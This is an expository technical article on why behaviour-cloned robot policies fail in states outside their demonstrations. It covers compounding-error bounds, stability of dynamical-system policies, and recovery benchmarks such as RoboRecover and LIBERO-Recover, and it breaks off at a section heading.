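# Why imitation-learned policies fail on out-of-sample states, and what stability guarantees can and cannot deliver

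## Policies learned from demonstrations, and policies written as vector fields

Imitation learning trains a machine, usually a robot, to reproduce a task from recordings of someone doing it. The usual reason for using it, given by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, is that people who know a task can show it even when they could not program it. But the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. A robot that drifts, is bumped or starts somewhere else has to act in situations outside the recordings, where it can behave very badly. Some researchers try to prevent this by restricting the mathematical form of the learned behaviour so that they can prove a guarantee that holds from every starting point.

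### Cloning a demonstrator

For a robot arm lifting a small cube off a table, the *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant: the arm's joint angles, the gripper's opening and the cube's position. An *action* is the command the arm receives for the next fraction of a second, and a *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action. Running the policy step after step produces a trajectory called a *rollout*, and the *horizon* is the maximum number of steps. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states together with the actions a person chose. The person may push the arm through the motion by hand, steer it from a distance, or perform the task without the robot while sensors record it. Hu, Abu-Dakka and colleagues (2024) describe all three methods in *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* and note that hand-guiding suits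 some robots poorly, such as legged ones.

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as material for regression, the statistical fitting of a function to known inputs and outputs. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, write the training problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2 ,$$

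where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recorded state-action pairs and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, usually a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. The average runs over recorded pairs and nothing else. Its value in the states that the demonstrator visits is the *on-expert error*. A state that no demonstrator visited contributes no term to the sum, so the network can output anything there at no cost.

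In use, the policy runs in a feedback loop. It reads a state and moves the arm, which changes the next state it reads. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of physical interaction, in which a robot's actions alter both its surroundings and the observations available for its next decision. Training has no such loop, because the pairs are fixed and a wrong answer on one doesn't change the next. Compounding error occurs in a rollout when a wrong action changes all the later inputs, and the gap to the demonstration can grow larger than the on-expert error suggests.

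A low training loss is therefore only a proxy for what the user wants, and it can be a poor one. Mandlekar and colleagues saved each policy at many points during training and tested every saved version in simulation. The version with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations had a success rate 10% to 100% lower than that of the best version.

Concern about states missing from the demonstrations is about as old as imitation learning. Osa and colleagues count a road-following network from the late 1980s, which steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, among the method's earliest successes. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network therefore copied a formula rather than a driver. The pictures showed the road from many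 positions and angles, so the training data included steering corrections for off-centre positions. Pomerleau warned that a real driver's accurate driving would not supply these corrections, and that the network would also need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then trained a network on a real driver's steering. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to get back there, so Pomerleau shifted every camera image sideways in software, seven times to each side in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering label to match. With these added images, about five minutes of human driving was enough to train the network, which drove a van at up to 20 miles per hour. The shifted images only cover positions within 1.75 metres of the driver's line. The method also requires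 knowing the right correction, which is easy to work out for a van on a road but much harder for a robot arm that has half-grasped a can.

### Three routes out of the demonstrated states

An *out-of-sample state* is a state away from those in the demonstrations. A policy's own errors can lead there, as when the van strays from the centre of an empty road, and so can an outside disturbance. The robot may also start from a point where no demonstration began. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, split disturbances into spatial ones, which suddenly displace the arm or its target, and temporal ones, which make the robot wait, for instance until a person has cleared the workspace.

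A new starting point displaces the state once, and the policy has the rest of the horizon to recover. A push also displaces it once, but can come late, when little time is left. The policy's own error recurs at every step, and its size depends on the states that earlier errors have led to. Good recovery from one displaced start is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a policy can recover from its own repeated errors.

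### Motion as a vector field

The work on guarantees starts from a different way of writing a policy. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space. If $x$ is the robot's position, measured say in joint angles or in the coordinates of its hand, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)$$

makes the arrow $f(x)$ the velocity that the robot should have at $x$. This is a *dynamical-system policy*. To get a rollout, one picks a starting point and follows the arrows.

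A pen on a sheet of paper is enough to show the vocabulary. Let the goal be the origin, let the pen have coordinates $(u,v)$, and let

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-3v .$$

At the point $(1,1)$ the arrow is $(-1,-3)$, which points steeply down and a little to the left. A pen that starts there is at $(e^{-t},e^{-3t})$ after time $t$, so it draws the curve $v=u^3$, called a *trajectory*. The pen drops quickly at first, then approaches the origin almost along the horizontal axis. At the origin both velocities are zero and the pen stays put, so the origin is an *equilibrium*. Under these equations, the pen approaches the origin from every other starting point.

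If we change the first equation to $du/dt=-u(1-u/10)$, the new velocity differs from the old one by at most 0.1 for $u$ between 0 and 1. A regression on a few shaky drawings that start near $(1,1)$ might return either field. But the new field has a second equilibrium at $(10,0)$. A pen that starts at $(10,2)$ comes to rest there, and one that starts at $(12,0)$ moves away from the goal and keeps going.

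In practice, fitted policies can fail much closer to the data. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard fitted three standard regression methods to three demonstrations of a motion in the plane. With one method, trajectories reached the target only if they started in a narrow area around the demonstrations. With the other two, even trajectories that started in that area stopped somewhere other than the target.

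Their own method also fits $f$ to recorded positions and velocities. One version of it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert f(x_i)-\dot{x}_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $T$ counts the recorded points and $\dot{x}_i$ is the recorded velocity at $x_i$. Read the position as the state and the velocity as the action, and up to a constant factor this is the behaviour-cloning objective again. What differs is the set of functions over which the fit may search. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard build $f$ by blending a few simple linear fields, typically fewer than ten, and constrain the blend so that every trajectory ends at the target (stability). Later methods demand that trajectories also approach one another (contraction).

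Before Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, *Trajectory formation for imitation with nonlinear dynamical systems* (2001) approximated a demonstrated movement by the best-fitting mixture of differential equations, and the movement primitives of 2002 developed into a widely used form. Hu and colleagues describe a movement primitive as a damped spring that pulls the robot to the goal, plus a learned force that shapes the path and fades as an internal clock runs down. Its equation has the form $dx/dt=f(x,t)$, with time as an input. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard removed the clock. If someone holds the arm still for ten seconds, a policy $f(x)$ continues from where the arm is, whereas a clock keeps running during the pause and needs a rule for resetting it. They grant that a clock is useful, especially when timing is essential to the motion and only one demonstration exists.

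A vector field that does not depend on time has only one arrow at each point, so two trajectories cannot cross, and a single trajectory cannot pass through the same point in two directions. This makes a figure of eight impossible in the plane. The usual solution is to include both position and velocity in the state $x$, so that the two passes through the crossing point become different states.

The arrows give only the desired motion, and a low-level controller turns it into motor commands. The robot therefore has two loops. The outer loop reads the position and returns the next desired velocity, and the inner loop drives the joints to follow it. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard assume that the inner loop's output stays bounded when its input does, but they do not require it to be accurate. They treat its inaccuracies as further disturbances for the outer loop to absorb. A proof about $f$ therefore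 applies primarily to the planned motion.

### Two datasets and two error measures

Much of the evidence on dynamical-system policies comes from handwriting. *LASA Handwriting Dataset* (Khansari-Zadeh, 2010) contains 30 motions drawn on a tablet computer. Twenty-six consist of a single pattern and four combine several. Each motion has seven demonstrations of 1,000 points, with positions, velocities and accelerations. The seven demonstrations start fairly close together, so most of the plane is out-of-sample. Some of them also intersect, which a vector field in the plane cannot reproduce. The data suit the theory well because every motion is two-dimensional, ends at the origin, and involves no objects to manipulate or collide with.

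Robomimic, the benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues released, is harder. People used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms through five tasks. For most tasks one set holds 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator. Another holds 300 by six operators, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The average number of steps per demonstration gives an idea of both difficulty and skill:

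| Task | What the robot must do | Experienced operators | Six operators of mixed skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | lift a small cube | 48 | 104 |
| Can | move a drinks can from a large bin to a small one | 116 | 209 |
| Square | fit a square nut over a rod | 151 | 269 |
| Transport | pass a hammer between two arms and put it in a bin | 469 | 653 |
| Tool Hang | assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it | 480 | not recorded |

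Mandlekar and colleagues score a policy by the share of 50 rollouts that complete the task within a step limit. For the experienced operators' data, the limit is 400 steps on the three shorter tasks and 700 on the two longer ones. The researchers left deliberate disturbances to future work, so their success rates cover the policy's own errors and new object placements, but not pushes. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) still uses the benchmark, training on the mixed-skill demonstrations for the Lift, Can and Square tasks with two small camera images as the only input.

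Work on dynamical-system policies uses the same recordings for a different test. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, were the first in that line of work to use Robomimic. Their state consists of either six numbers for the position and orientation of the robot's hand or fourteen for the positions and velocities of its joints, and it does not include the position of the can or the cube. They report how far a rollout lies from the demonstrations, not whether the can ends up in the bin. A good score on Robomimic may therefore refer to either task completion or close tracking of the demonstrated arm movement, depending on the paper.

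Distance from a demonstration can itself mean two things. *Mean squared error* compares the two trajectories moment by moment,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert \hat{x}_t-x_t\rVert^2 ,$$

with $\hat{x}_t$ the rollout, $x_t$ the demonstration and $H$ their common length. *Dynamic time warping* first looks for the best way to match the points of one trajectory with those of the other. A point may have several partners, but the matching has to keep the order and has to join start to start and end to end. The measure is the sum of the distances between matched points under the best matching.

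Suppose a demonstration along a line passes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, and a rollout pauses for one step at the start and passes through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The mean squared error is 0.6, but the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance is zero because the two follow the same path and differ only in timing. Abyaneh and colleagues prefer DTW because the path matters more than the speed in many robot tasks, and they train with a smoothed version called soft-DTW. DTW would be the wrong choice for a task like catching a ball, where timing matters.

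Khansari-Zadeh and Billard scored their fits by comparing the direction and length of predicted and recorded velocities at the recorded points. This on-expert error involves no rollout and does not measure the fit elsewhere in the space.

Abyaneh and colleagues tested a behaviour-cloning baseline on the handwriting data. The cloned policy had a mean squared error of 0.04 when it started where the demonstrations start. The error rose to 8.63, more than two hundred times as much, when they drew new starting points from a small region around the demonstrated ones, with a radius of one tenth of the start's distance from the origin. Some of these trajectories never reached the target.

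## How a cloned policy leaves the demonstrated states, and what it does there

In the handwriting test, the cloned policy started from a new point. The oldest theoretical result on behaviour cloning instead bounds how much a policy's own errors can worsen its performance.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the feedback loop breaks the standard supervised learning assumption that the inputs a model receives in use are drawn independently from the same distribution as its training inputs. They proved a bound on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert it copies, and this bound grows with the square of the horizon.

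A simple version of the argument takes a few lines. Let a task last $T$ steps, let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let the expert's own cost be zero. In the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Until its first mistake the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in one of the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon$. From there we assume the worst, a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at each of the $T-t$ steps that remain. The expected cost is then at most

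$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, this comes to 50.5. If each mistake added a cost of 1 at its own step and had no later effect, the expected cost would be $\epsilon T=1$.

The sum somewhat overstates the damage, because a policy can make its first mistake only once. If every step carries an independent 1% risk, the exact figure for 100 steps is 37.2. At 200 steps the bound is 201, which exceeds the maximum possible damage, so it gives no useful limit.

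Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the theorem in its usual form,

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the expert. The extra term is about twice the sum above because $\epsilon$ is now an average over the $T$ steps, and the mistakes may all come early. A policy that errs on the first step with probability $T\epsilon$, and on no other step, has the same average error, and each failure costs it the full $T$.

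The theorem assumes that costs are bounded, the horizon is fixed, and $\epsilon$ is the true error rate in the expert's states, which a low training loss does not ensure. It also counts any deviation from the expert's action as a full error, which suits a game controller with a few buttons but not continuous actions. If a network outputs a steering angle of 3.02 degrees where the driver chose 3.00, that counts as an error, so $\epsilon$ would be close to 1 and the bound would be uninformative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous.

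The theorem assumes nothing about what happens after the first mistake. That makes it pessimistic, but on some problems cloning really is about this bad. Ross and colleagues quote a 2006 example from Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using each prediction as its next input. By the formula they quote, a model that errs 1% of the time on correct inputs makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it runs on its own output.

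In many tasks, the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In these tasks, $u$ stays small however long the task is. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, so with $u=5$ the example above gives 5 instead of 50.5. However, $\epsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in the states the policy reaches in its own rollouts. Behaviour cloning controls the error only in the expert's states, and a clone that never saw the expert recover does not benefit from the expert's ability to do so. Their algorithm DAgger addresses this by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches.

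### When the horizon drops out

The quadratic bound led people to believe that behaviour cloning needs far more demonstrations as tasks get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how one counts the errors.

With 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, a policy that disagrees with the expert on 100 of the 10,000 decisions has an error rate of 0.01. If every demonstration contains one disagreement, the policy would have left the expert's path in every run. If all 100 disagreements fall in the same demonstration, it would have left the path in one run out of 100, and its average cost per run is at most 1. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the share of trajectories with at least one disagreement differs, and Foster and colleagues build their analysis on this share.

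If the expert is deterministic, the share of runs with at least one disagreement is the same whether the expert acts and we record what the clone would have done, or the clone acts and we record what the expert would have done. This is because a run without any disagreement is equally likely in both cases. We can therefore estimate from demonstrations alone how often the clone's own rollouts will include a disagreement with the expert.

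The training method is behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)} ,$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ demonstrations and $h$ over the $H$ steps of each. This is the same as choosing the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

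$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, so the left side is the clone's shortfall. $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear in the bound. Suppose a task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the learner chooses among a million policies. Then, with 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the clone's success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. A neural network can express far more than a million policies, but Foster and colleagues also give a version for infinite classes.

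This result requires using the same policy at every step, because a separate policy for each step makes $\log|\Pi|$ grow in proportion to the horizon $H$. It also requires that the total reward $R$ not grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn 1, then $R=H$ and the shortfall grows with the horizon, though linearly rather than quadratically. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. When every step also carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow quadratically with the horizon.

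The policy class must also contain the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that errors can amplify again when it does not. A learner with unlimited computing time could avoid this amplification, but an efficient algorithm can only reduce it to a limited extent. Finally, the proof requires the clone to match the expert's action probabilities very closely. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no learner can do this for deterministic policies with continuous actions, so the proof does not apply to most robot arms.

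Foster and colleagues also tested cloned policies on a simulated two-legged walker, over horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and on the Atari game BeamRider, over 50 to 300. They scaled the rewards so that a longer run could not earn more. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. The walker has continuous actions, so the shortfall can grow exponentially in such systems but does not always do so. Even so, they expect cloned policies to be unstable in practice, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when this happens.

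### Extrapolation

Both bounds limit how badly the policy can do after its first mistake, but neither describes what it does. How badly it actually does depends on its output in states that the training objective doesn't include. The lack of training in those states is a separate problem from the growth of error, since even a policy that never erred in the demonstrated states would face it after a push out of them.

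A very small network is enough to show how little the demonstrations settle. A robot moves along a line towards a goal at $x=0$. Every demonstration starts at $x=1$ and approaches from the right with velocity $-x$. The policy has two units of a standard kind, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero:

$$\pi(x)=v\,\max(0,x)+w\,\max(0,-x).$$

Training brings $v$ to $-1$. But $w$ multiplies a quantity that is zero at every recorded position, so the demonstrations don't affect it and it keeps its random initial value. Suppose someone pushes the robot past the goal to $x=-1$, where its velocity is $w$. The robot returns to the goal if $w$ is positive, stays where it is if $w$ is zero, and moves away faster and faster if $w$ is negative. The policy fits the demonstrations perfectly in all three cases. If the initial weights are as likely to be negative as positive, half of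 the trained robots move away. Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight a little at each step, would drive $w$ to zero, and the robot would stay at $x=-1$ instead of returning to the goal.

In a large network, most units respond to at least some recorded states, so the output near the data tends to continue what the network learned there. Farther from the data, the training objective has the same value whatever the network outputs, so the output depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the details of training.

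More demonstrations of the same kind do not necessarily solve the problem either. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A person drove the training laps, each of which supplied about 1,000 images. Adding laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. This is consistent with the log-loss result, where more demonstrations always lower the bound, because that result assumes that the policy class contains the expert. The kart controller was a linear function of the colours of 475 pixels, which almost certainly cannot reproduce a human driver.

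### What the failures look like

Some policies simply diverge, as the kart does when it leaves the track.

Other cloned policies stop in the wrong place. Ross and colleagues also cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. nearly perfectly, and the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so the demonstrations included no examples of getting past an obstacle from right next to it. Walking into a wall has the same effect as doing nothing, so the policy and its surroundings can together create a false rest point even where the policy's output is never zero.

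A third pattern is repetition. If a deterministic policy depends only on the present state and its actions return it to an earlier state, it will repeat those actions unless something outside intervenes. Real robots rarely return to exactly the same state, but they come close. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects failures of simulated robot arms, including one in which a carton of orange juice had tipped over. The policy kept reaching for it with a grasp suited to an upright carton. After several attempts, the gripper was straying further from the carton, and the policy had still not tried another angle.

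The policy may also resume the task at the wrong stage. In another of these cases, the gripper missed a bowl, closed on nothing, and then followed the usual route to the plate where the bowl belonged. A closed gripper just above a bowl looks much like a gripper holding one, which may be why the policy went on to the next stage. In a third case, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The robot had to move the bowl aside first, but it reached straight for the bottle and pushed the bowl into a worse position. This policy had been trained on recovery demonstrations. Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how common each pattern is.

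### Recovery from the middle of a task

Most current general-purpose robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. They are commonly tested on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks. The best models now complete nearly all of these tasks from the standard starting positions, but that is weak evidence of what they do after something has gone wrong.

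*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts each test partway through a failed attempt. Li and colleagues recorded runs that went off course and marked the point after which each run stayed off course. To recreate that point, they reset the simulator and replay the recorded actions up to it. They kept a scenario only if the replay put the robot's hand and the objects within 2 millimetres of their original positions. The policy under test then takes over with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. Every policy therefore faces the same state, and its recovery score doesn't depend on how often it gets into trouble.

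The benchmark has 2,000 scenarios, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots. On each platform, 800 are for training and 200 for testing. All the RoboTwin scenarios come from failures that policies produced on their own. Such failures are rarer in LIBERO, and only 42 of its 200 test scenarios come from them. In another 127, random noise disturbed the robot's movements early in the run, and in the remaining 31, human operators steered the robot into trouble.

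Every scenario has two labels. The *recovery stage* is the part of the task that the policy has to resume: approaching an object, making contact with it, moving it or placing it. The *deviation type* is what has gone wrong:

- **Wrong target:** the robot is dealing with the wrong object or the wrong goal area.
- **Wrong pose:** the robot and the object are badly positioned relative to each other.
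- **Stage rollback:** the robot has lost a grasp or other progress it had already made.
- **Scene change:** earlier contact has rearranged the scene, so that the old way of continuing no longer works.

Three annotators assigned the labels by majority vote. They agreed on the stage about 92% of the time and on the deviation type about 83%. Nine of the sixteen possible combinations occur in the test sets.

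All six policies tested on LIBERO did much worse from the recovery points:

| Policy | Success from the standard start | Success from the recovery point |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

UnifoLM performs best from the standard start but ranks fourth at recovering. Its gap to π0.5 is 16.4 points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 23.8). Most of the differences among the four middle-ranked policies could be due to chance.

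The absolute recovery rates depend partly on how the scenarios were selected. Li and colleagues had four reference policies attempt each candidate scenario five times, and kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. On LIBERO the four were π0, π0.5, Being-H0.5 and UnifoLM, which are also four of the six policies in the table. Removing the easiest and hardest scenarios pushes these policies' average towards the middle, and it came out at 49%. So π0.5's recovery rate of 64.40% doesn't mean that it recovers from about two thirds of the trouble it gets into in ordinary use. Its results on RoboTwin give a hint of how strong the effect is. It succeeds there in only 34.50% of runs from the standard start, and in almost the same share, 32.60%, from the recovery points.

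Comparisons between policies are more informative, but they depend on which policy's failure produced each scenario. On RoboTwin, a policy recovered from its own failures in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best of the other five recovered in 58% to 70% on the same scenarios. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since each scenario was included because its source policy had failed there, and the best of the other five was picked after the results were known. Selection probably also lowers π0.5's score on the 42 unaided LIBERO failures, where it scores 58.1% to Cosmos-Policy's 70.5%, because 12 of the 42 are π0.5's own failures and none are Cosmos-Policy's.

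Still, at least one policy succeeded at least once in every RoboTwin scenario and in all but one of the LIBERO scenarios, so recovery was possible in those scenarios. Policies that do similarly well on the standard task behaved very differently in these states, as one would expect if training leaves behaviour outside the training data largely undetermined. Recovery also depended on the stage of the task. On RoboTwin, the policy LingBot-VA corrected a wrong pose in 86% of attempts while approaching an object, but in only 22% while placing one.

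Robustness to a changed starting scene doesn't reliably carry over to recovery either. Li and colleagues compared their results with published scores on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's initial position before the run begins. Fast-WAM scored 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus and Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2%, but Fast-WAM did slightly better from the recovery points.

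Li and colleagues also raised π0.5's success rate from 64.4% to 74.0% by starting it 30 steps before the recovery point, so part of the difficulty had built up during those steps. This kind of rewind requires a simulator, because a real robot cannot undo events such as a spill. When they instead handed control for 30 steps to a second network, trained on other policies' successful recoveries, the rate was 71.2%. A human operator who took over at the recovery point succeeded in 82% of 50 scenarios.

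### Failures sorted by what they require

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO-Recover without filtering scenarios by success rate. Its 2,178 scenarios all come from failures that policies produced on their own in the 130 LIBERO tasks. A vision-language model watched each video, located the failure and proposed a difficulty level, and human reviewers checked its answers. For each attempt, the simulator loads the saved state, shifts the movable objects by up to 2 centimetres, and gives the policy 520 steps to finish the original task. The policy gets ten attempts at each scenario, five starting with the gripper open and five with it fully closed. Starting with the gripper closed adds a handicap that the original failure may not have included.

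The difficulty level depends on what has to happen before the task can continue. The success rates below are averages over six models and four groups of tasks, calculated from the results that Liu and colleagues report:

| Level | What recovery requires | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | repeating the failed action | 33% |
| 2 | adapting the action, for example grasping from another side | 22% |
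| 3 | first restoring the object, for example setting it upright | 14% |
| 4 | first clearing something else out of the way | 3% |

No model completed any level-4 scenario in the largest group, which has 100 tasks. The decline is less regular for individual models, and GR00T-N1.5 did better at level 2 than at level 1 in two of the four groups. Seven of the sixteen results for π0 match those for OpenVLA-OFT to the decimal, which may be a copying error.

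Overall, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the standard LIBERO runs and 23.0% of the recovery runs, while GR00T-N1.5 completed 86.5% and 17.8%. These recovery rates are far below those in RoboRecover, but the two benchmarks are hard to compare. RoboRecover dropped every scenario in which the reference policies failed nearly all attempts, while LIBERO-Recover kept such cases and added the closed gripper. Every RoboRecover scenario is also known to be solvable because it was completed at least twice, whereas reviewers judged from video whether the LIBERO-Recover test scenarios were solvable. The π0 models also differ, since Liu and colleagues trained their own on top of a different language model. Both benchmarks exist only in simulation.

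A policy can reach a state from which it no longer recovers. In one example, GR00T failed to stack one bowl on another, and Liu and colleagues restarted the same policy from states saved every 20 steps during that attempt. It completed the task from the two states saved before the failure but failed from every later one, as its repeated attempts moved the scene further from anything in the demonstrations.

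Recovery also became less likely as the number of actions the policies carried out between observations rose from 4 to 32. Giving the policies earlier images as well as the current one helped a little, raising OpenVLA-OFT from 23.0% to 26.8%. That fits the failures in which a policy resumes the wrong stage, because a single image may not show which steps have already succeeded.

The most direct remedy is to demonstrate recoveries. Four operators recorded 3,184 of them from 413 failure states that Liu and colleagues kept out of the test. After training on these together with the original demonstrations, GR00T's recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 23.0% to 25.4%. On the standard tasks, where a policy also has to recover from its own mistakes, GR00T's success rate rose from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on these tasks, and its success rate fell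 from 97.1% to 96.6%.

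## Why errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous

The quadratic bound and the log-loss bound are useful only if the clone matches the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which regression on continuous actions cannot achieve.

### Exact matches

Simchowitz and colleagues demonstrate this with an easy regression problem. A learner sees the exact values of an unknown function at $n$ random points between 0 and 1, and the function's slope is at most 1. Connecting the points with straight lines gives a typical error of about $1/n$. But the function can rise or dip by any small amount between neighbouring points, so an exact prediction would require picking the one correct value from a continuum. For a suitable class of functions, the probability that the prediction at a new point is not exactly right is 1, whatever $n$ is. Even with 1,000 points and a typical error of about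 0.001, neither bound gives a useful limit.

Ignoring mismatches below some tolerance, say a hundredth of a degree, doesn't make the proofs apply, because they rely on the clone staying in the expert's states until its first mistake. An action that is off by a hundredth of a degree leads to a slightly different state, and the clone picks its next action there. How the difference then changes depends on the system under control.

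### Stability of the system and stability under the expert

Let the next state be $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$. Here $u_t$ is the action, which control theorists call the input, and the *dynamics* $f$ describe how the robot and its surroundings respond. Suppose we run the system twice, once from $x_1$ with inputs $u_k$ and once from $x_1'$ with inputs $u_k'$. The system is *exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable* if there are constants $C\ge 1$ and $0<\rho<1$ such that, for all starting states and inputs,

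$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert .$$

The first term limits the effect of different starting states, and the sum limits the effect of different inputs. Both effects fade by the factor $\rho$ per step, but $C$ allows the gap to grow before it shrinks. If the two runs start together and their inputs differ by $\delta$ at every step, the gap never exceeds $C\delta/(1-\rho)$, however long the runs are. For $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, this bound is $10\delta$.

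The system is *open-loop stable* if the inequality holds for inputs fixed in advance. It is *stable under the expert* if the inequality holds when the expert controls the system and the inputs are disturbances $v_t$ added to the expert's actions, so that $u_t=\pi^*(x_t)+v_t$. A system can have either property without the other. For example, $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ roughly doubles any gap at every step, but an expert that chooses $u=-1.5x$ makes it stable. The system $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$ is open-loop stable, but the policy $u=0.2x$ makes it unstable.

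Open-loop stability is a strong condition, but many robot arms come close to meeting it by design. In *end-effector control*, the policy outputs a desired hand position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. This controller makes the response to position commands stable, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). In the slides of a talk, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie remark that unstable systems are real in aeronautics but much less so in robotic manipulation.

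During a rollout, the learner's policy chooses the actions, so error growth depends on whether the system is stable under that policy rather than under the expert's. If it is stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and the policy's output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in state, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the on-expert error summed over the steps. Errors then accumulate additively, so exponential growth is possible only if the learner's feedback loop is unstable. Stability under the expert doesn't rule this out. Zhang and colleagues explain that a learner that destabilises the system deviates from the expert's actions by ever larger amounts. These deviations enter the inequality for the expert's loop as exponentially growing inputs.

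### A one-dimensional example

In the system $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, an expert who plays $u=-0.4x$ halves $x$ at every step. Suppose $x$ stays within 0.0001 of zero throughout the demonstrations. A learner that plays $u=+0.2x$ reacts in the wrong direction, but its action differs from the expert's by only $0.6|x|$. This difference is at most 0.00006 in the demonstrated states, so a regression to the expert's actions would find that the learner fits the demonstrations very well.

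Suppose a disturbance moves the system to $x=0.001$. Under the learner's policy, $x$ grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, reaching about 0.0026 after 10 steps, 0.12 after 50 and 13.8 after 100. With no input at all, $x$ would have shrunk to less than a ten-millionth in the same 100 steps. The on-expert error was small only because $x$ hardly varied in the demonstrations, so even a completely wrong reaction to $x$ added almost nothing to the error.

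This example shows that a learner can fail in this way, not that it must. A learner that knew the factor 0.9 could keep the system stable by restricting itself to reactions $u=kx$ with $k$ between $-1.9$ and $0.1$. A learner that didn't know the factor could ignore $x$ and let the system settle on its own. To prove that every learner in some class fails, we need demonstrations that those learners cannot copy without making the system unstable.

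### Two systems that no single copy can stabilise

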